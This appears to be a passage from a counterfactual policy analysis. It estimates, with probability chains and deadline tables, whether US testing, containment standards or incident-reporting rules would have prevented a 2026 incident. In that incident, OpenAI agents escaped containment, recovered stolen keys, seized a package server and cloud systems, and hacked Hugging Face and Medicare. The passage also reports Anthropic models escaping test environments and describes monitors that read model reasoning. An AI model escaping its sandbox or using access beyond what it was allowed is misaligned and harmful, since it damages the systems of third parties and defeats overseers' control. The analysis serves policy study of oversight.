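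On the continued course, the AI Safety Institute would very probably have tested Astra along with UK AISI, and the NSA could have run classified hacking tests. BIS would have known about the training run, possibly for months, and some red-team results would have been due on 28 August, just before the release. Officials would have learned little from all this that they did not learn from the actual voluntary review. They would also have had about the same power, since Trump's officials had already persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

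Harris's officials might have been less willing than Trump's to accept the safeguards unchanged. But OpenAI could have reasonably argued that the filters were on in the public version and that defenders needed Astra to find flaws before attackers did. An institute that gave no verdicts on releases would have had trouble rejecting that argument. There is perhaps a 15 percent chance that federal action would have noticeably delayed or narrowed Astra's release.

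A likelier difference, with about a 70 percent chance, is that the institute would have published an unclassified summary of its Astra tests by October, whereas CAISI could not publish anything. The British findings came out in late September, almost four weeks after the release began. The two institutes took about as long to publish their Sonnet results in 2024. An American summary would have helped customers, but it probably would not have come out before they had to decide whether to use the model.

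The strongest restraint that autumn came from OpenAI itself. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1, Astra's successor.

### Harm before release

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both happened during training or internal testing. OpenAI also had an internal incident before it released Astra. On 19 July, 46 days before the release, agents running another model from the same family recovered stolen keys, regained administrator control of OpenAI's package server and took over part of its cloud systems. OpenAI stresses that this model's later training was different from Astra's. Anthropic also reported at the end of July that its models had broken out of test environments three times, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging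 Face hack*.

Biden's testing policy centered on a model's release date. That made sense when the main danger was a person using a chatbot to plan an attack, because that person could not use the model before its release. But an agent that can hack is dangerous as soon as its developer connects it to tools, and it may have been running inside the company for months before a government tester receives it.

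These cases are better evidence of what release testing cannot catch than of its overall value, and they probably make it look less useful than it is. When a tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, no incident follows and nobody can count the harm avoided. UK AISI found several vulnerabilities in 2026 models, and fixing some of them may have prevented serious misuse.

Prosecution was another possible deterrent that did not depend on the drafts. Breaking into computers is already a crime, but Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may be unclear when the intruder is an AI agent. Harris's Justice Department would have faced the same uncertainty and could have acted only after a break-in.

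### What Harris might have added

Harris's officials would probably have revised the 2024 drafts, which this test has so far treated as her final policy. They would have had eighteen months before the attack to watch models improve. The best case for the continued course is that a well-staffed institute would have written standards for containing agents during internal tests, and that the White House would have required companies to report incidents promptly.

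**Containment standards.** Biden's national security memorandum required guidance for developers by April 2025, and the institute could have extended it to cover the companies' own test environments. Such a standard could have worked, judging by the automated monitors OpenAI now has. They read its models' written reasoning and notify staff of suspicious activity, and the company estimates they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has an interest in praising its new system, but the estimate is specific and fits the long trail of messages that METR found.

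Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so an alert alone would not have been enough. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If they had followed this rule in June, the tests would probably have stopped two weeks before the attack.

It is much less certain that the institute would have thought of this in time. UK AISI had far more money and good access to OpenAI's models, and the attack still happened. In reality, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published practices for runaway agents only in October 2026. That same month, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, who had both backed the 2024 bill for the institute, were still urging federal agencies to test whether models can escape their sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The author estimates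 a 30 percent chance that the institute would have issued suitable guidance by June 2026 and a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would then have followed it closely enough to prevent the attack, or 6 percent overall.

**Incident reports.** Here the deadline would have mattered a great deal. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would give companies 15 days to report an incident, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. New York's law allows 72 hours. Applied to OpenAI's three main warning signs, and assuming that each counted as an incident, the two deadlines give these dates:

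| Warning sign | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: staff notice forbidden internet access | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June: security alert | 12 July, during the break-in | 30 June |
| 5 July: staff find the server compromised | 20 July, after the break-in | 8 July |

Under a 15-day reporting deadline, only the first sign would have produced a report in time, and OpenAI's staff understood that sign least. California already had a 15-day rule for critical safety incidents, and it did not prevent the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have made reports on all three signs due before 11 July.

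There is little evidence that Harris would have imposed such a duty before July 2026. Biden's officials had not drafted one, and senators had removed incident tracking from the institute's job in 2024. Trump's June 2026 order shows that a president can respond quickly to more capable models, but it dealt with early access to new models and contained no duty to report accidents. Harris's advisers would have seen the same models and might well have made the same choice. There is perhaps a 10 percent chance that a federal duty to report within a few days would have been in force before the attack, not counting anything BIS required in its own rule.

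She would very likely have acted afterwards. OpenAI itself was asking Congress for mandatory rules by September, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A federal inquiry could also have started before METR's visit on 29 July and lasted longer than six days. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and expects these investigations could take weeks or months. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while searching its old records, so if investigators had pressed for that search in July, Australia might have been warned several weeks earlier.

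### A chain of estimates for the Hugging Face case

The reporting rule would have prevented the break-in only if five things had all gone right. The table gives the chance of each, assuming the steps above it succeeded. The first two figures come from the earlier estimates for October 2026 and are slightly high for July. The others are illustrative guesses, as nobody has the data to calculate them. The last column assumes BIS had adopted the Future of Life Institute's proposal for a one-week notice of unexpected dangerous abilities.

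| Step | Rule as drafted | With a one-week notice |
|---|---|---|
| BIS finishes the rule | 75% | 75% |
| Courts and Congress leave it in force | 68% | 68% |
| OpenAI reports a relevant warning sign before 11 July | 5% | 40% |
| An official acts on the report | 60% | 60% |
| The action prevents the break-in | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 0.8% | 6.1% |

For the last column, the calculation is:

0.75 × 0.68 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 0.061

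No step in that column has less than a 40 percent chance, yet the whole chain succeeds only about once in sixteen times. The one-week notice was itself unlikely, with about a 15 percent chance if BIS finished the rule. Weighting the two columns accordingly gives:

(0.15 × 6.1%) + (0.85 × 0.8%) ≈ 1.6%

The final 50 percent reflects what happened on 5 July. OpenAI found that agents had taken over its server. It repaired the flaw and resumed testing two days later, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. A call from an official could easily have led to another quick repair.

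The third step, OpenAI reporting a warning sign in time, matters most. If that step were certain, the total probability under the rule as drafted would rise to about 15 percent. If instead it were certain that the rule would be in force, or that the official's action would work, the total would only double, to about 1.5 percent. BIS could have come closest to ensuring a timely report by adding a short deadline for urgent findings to the rule it had already drafted.

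Containment standards and a separate order on incidents could also have prevented the break-in. With these included, the continued course would have had a 5 to 10 percent chance of preventing it. Most of that chance comes from measures nobody in the Biden administration had drafted, and this part of the estimate is the least certain.
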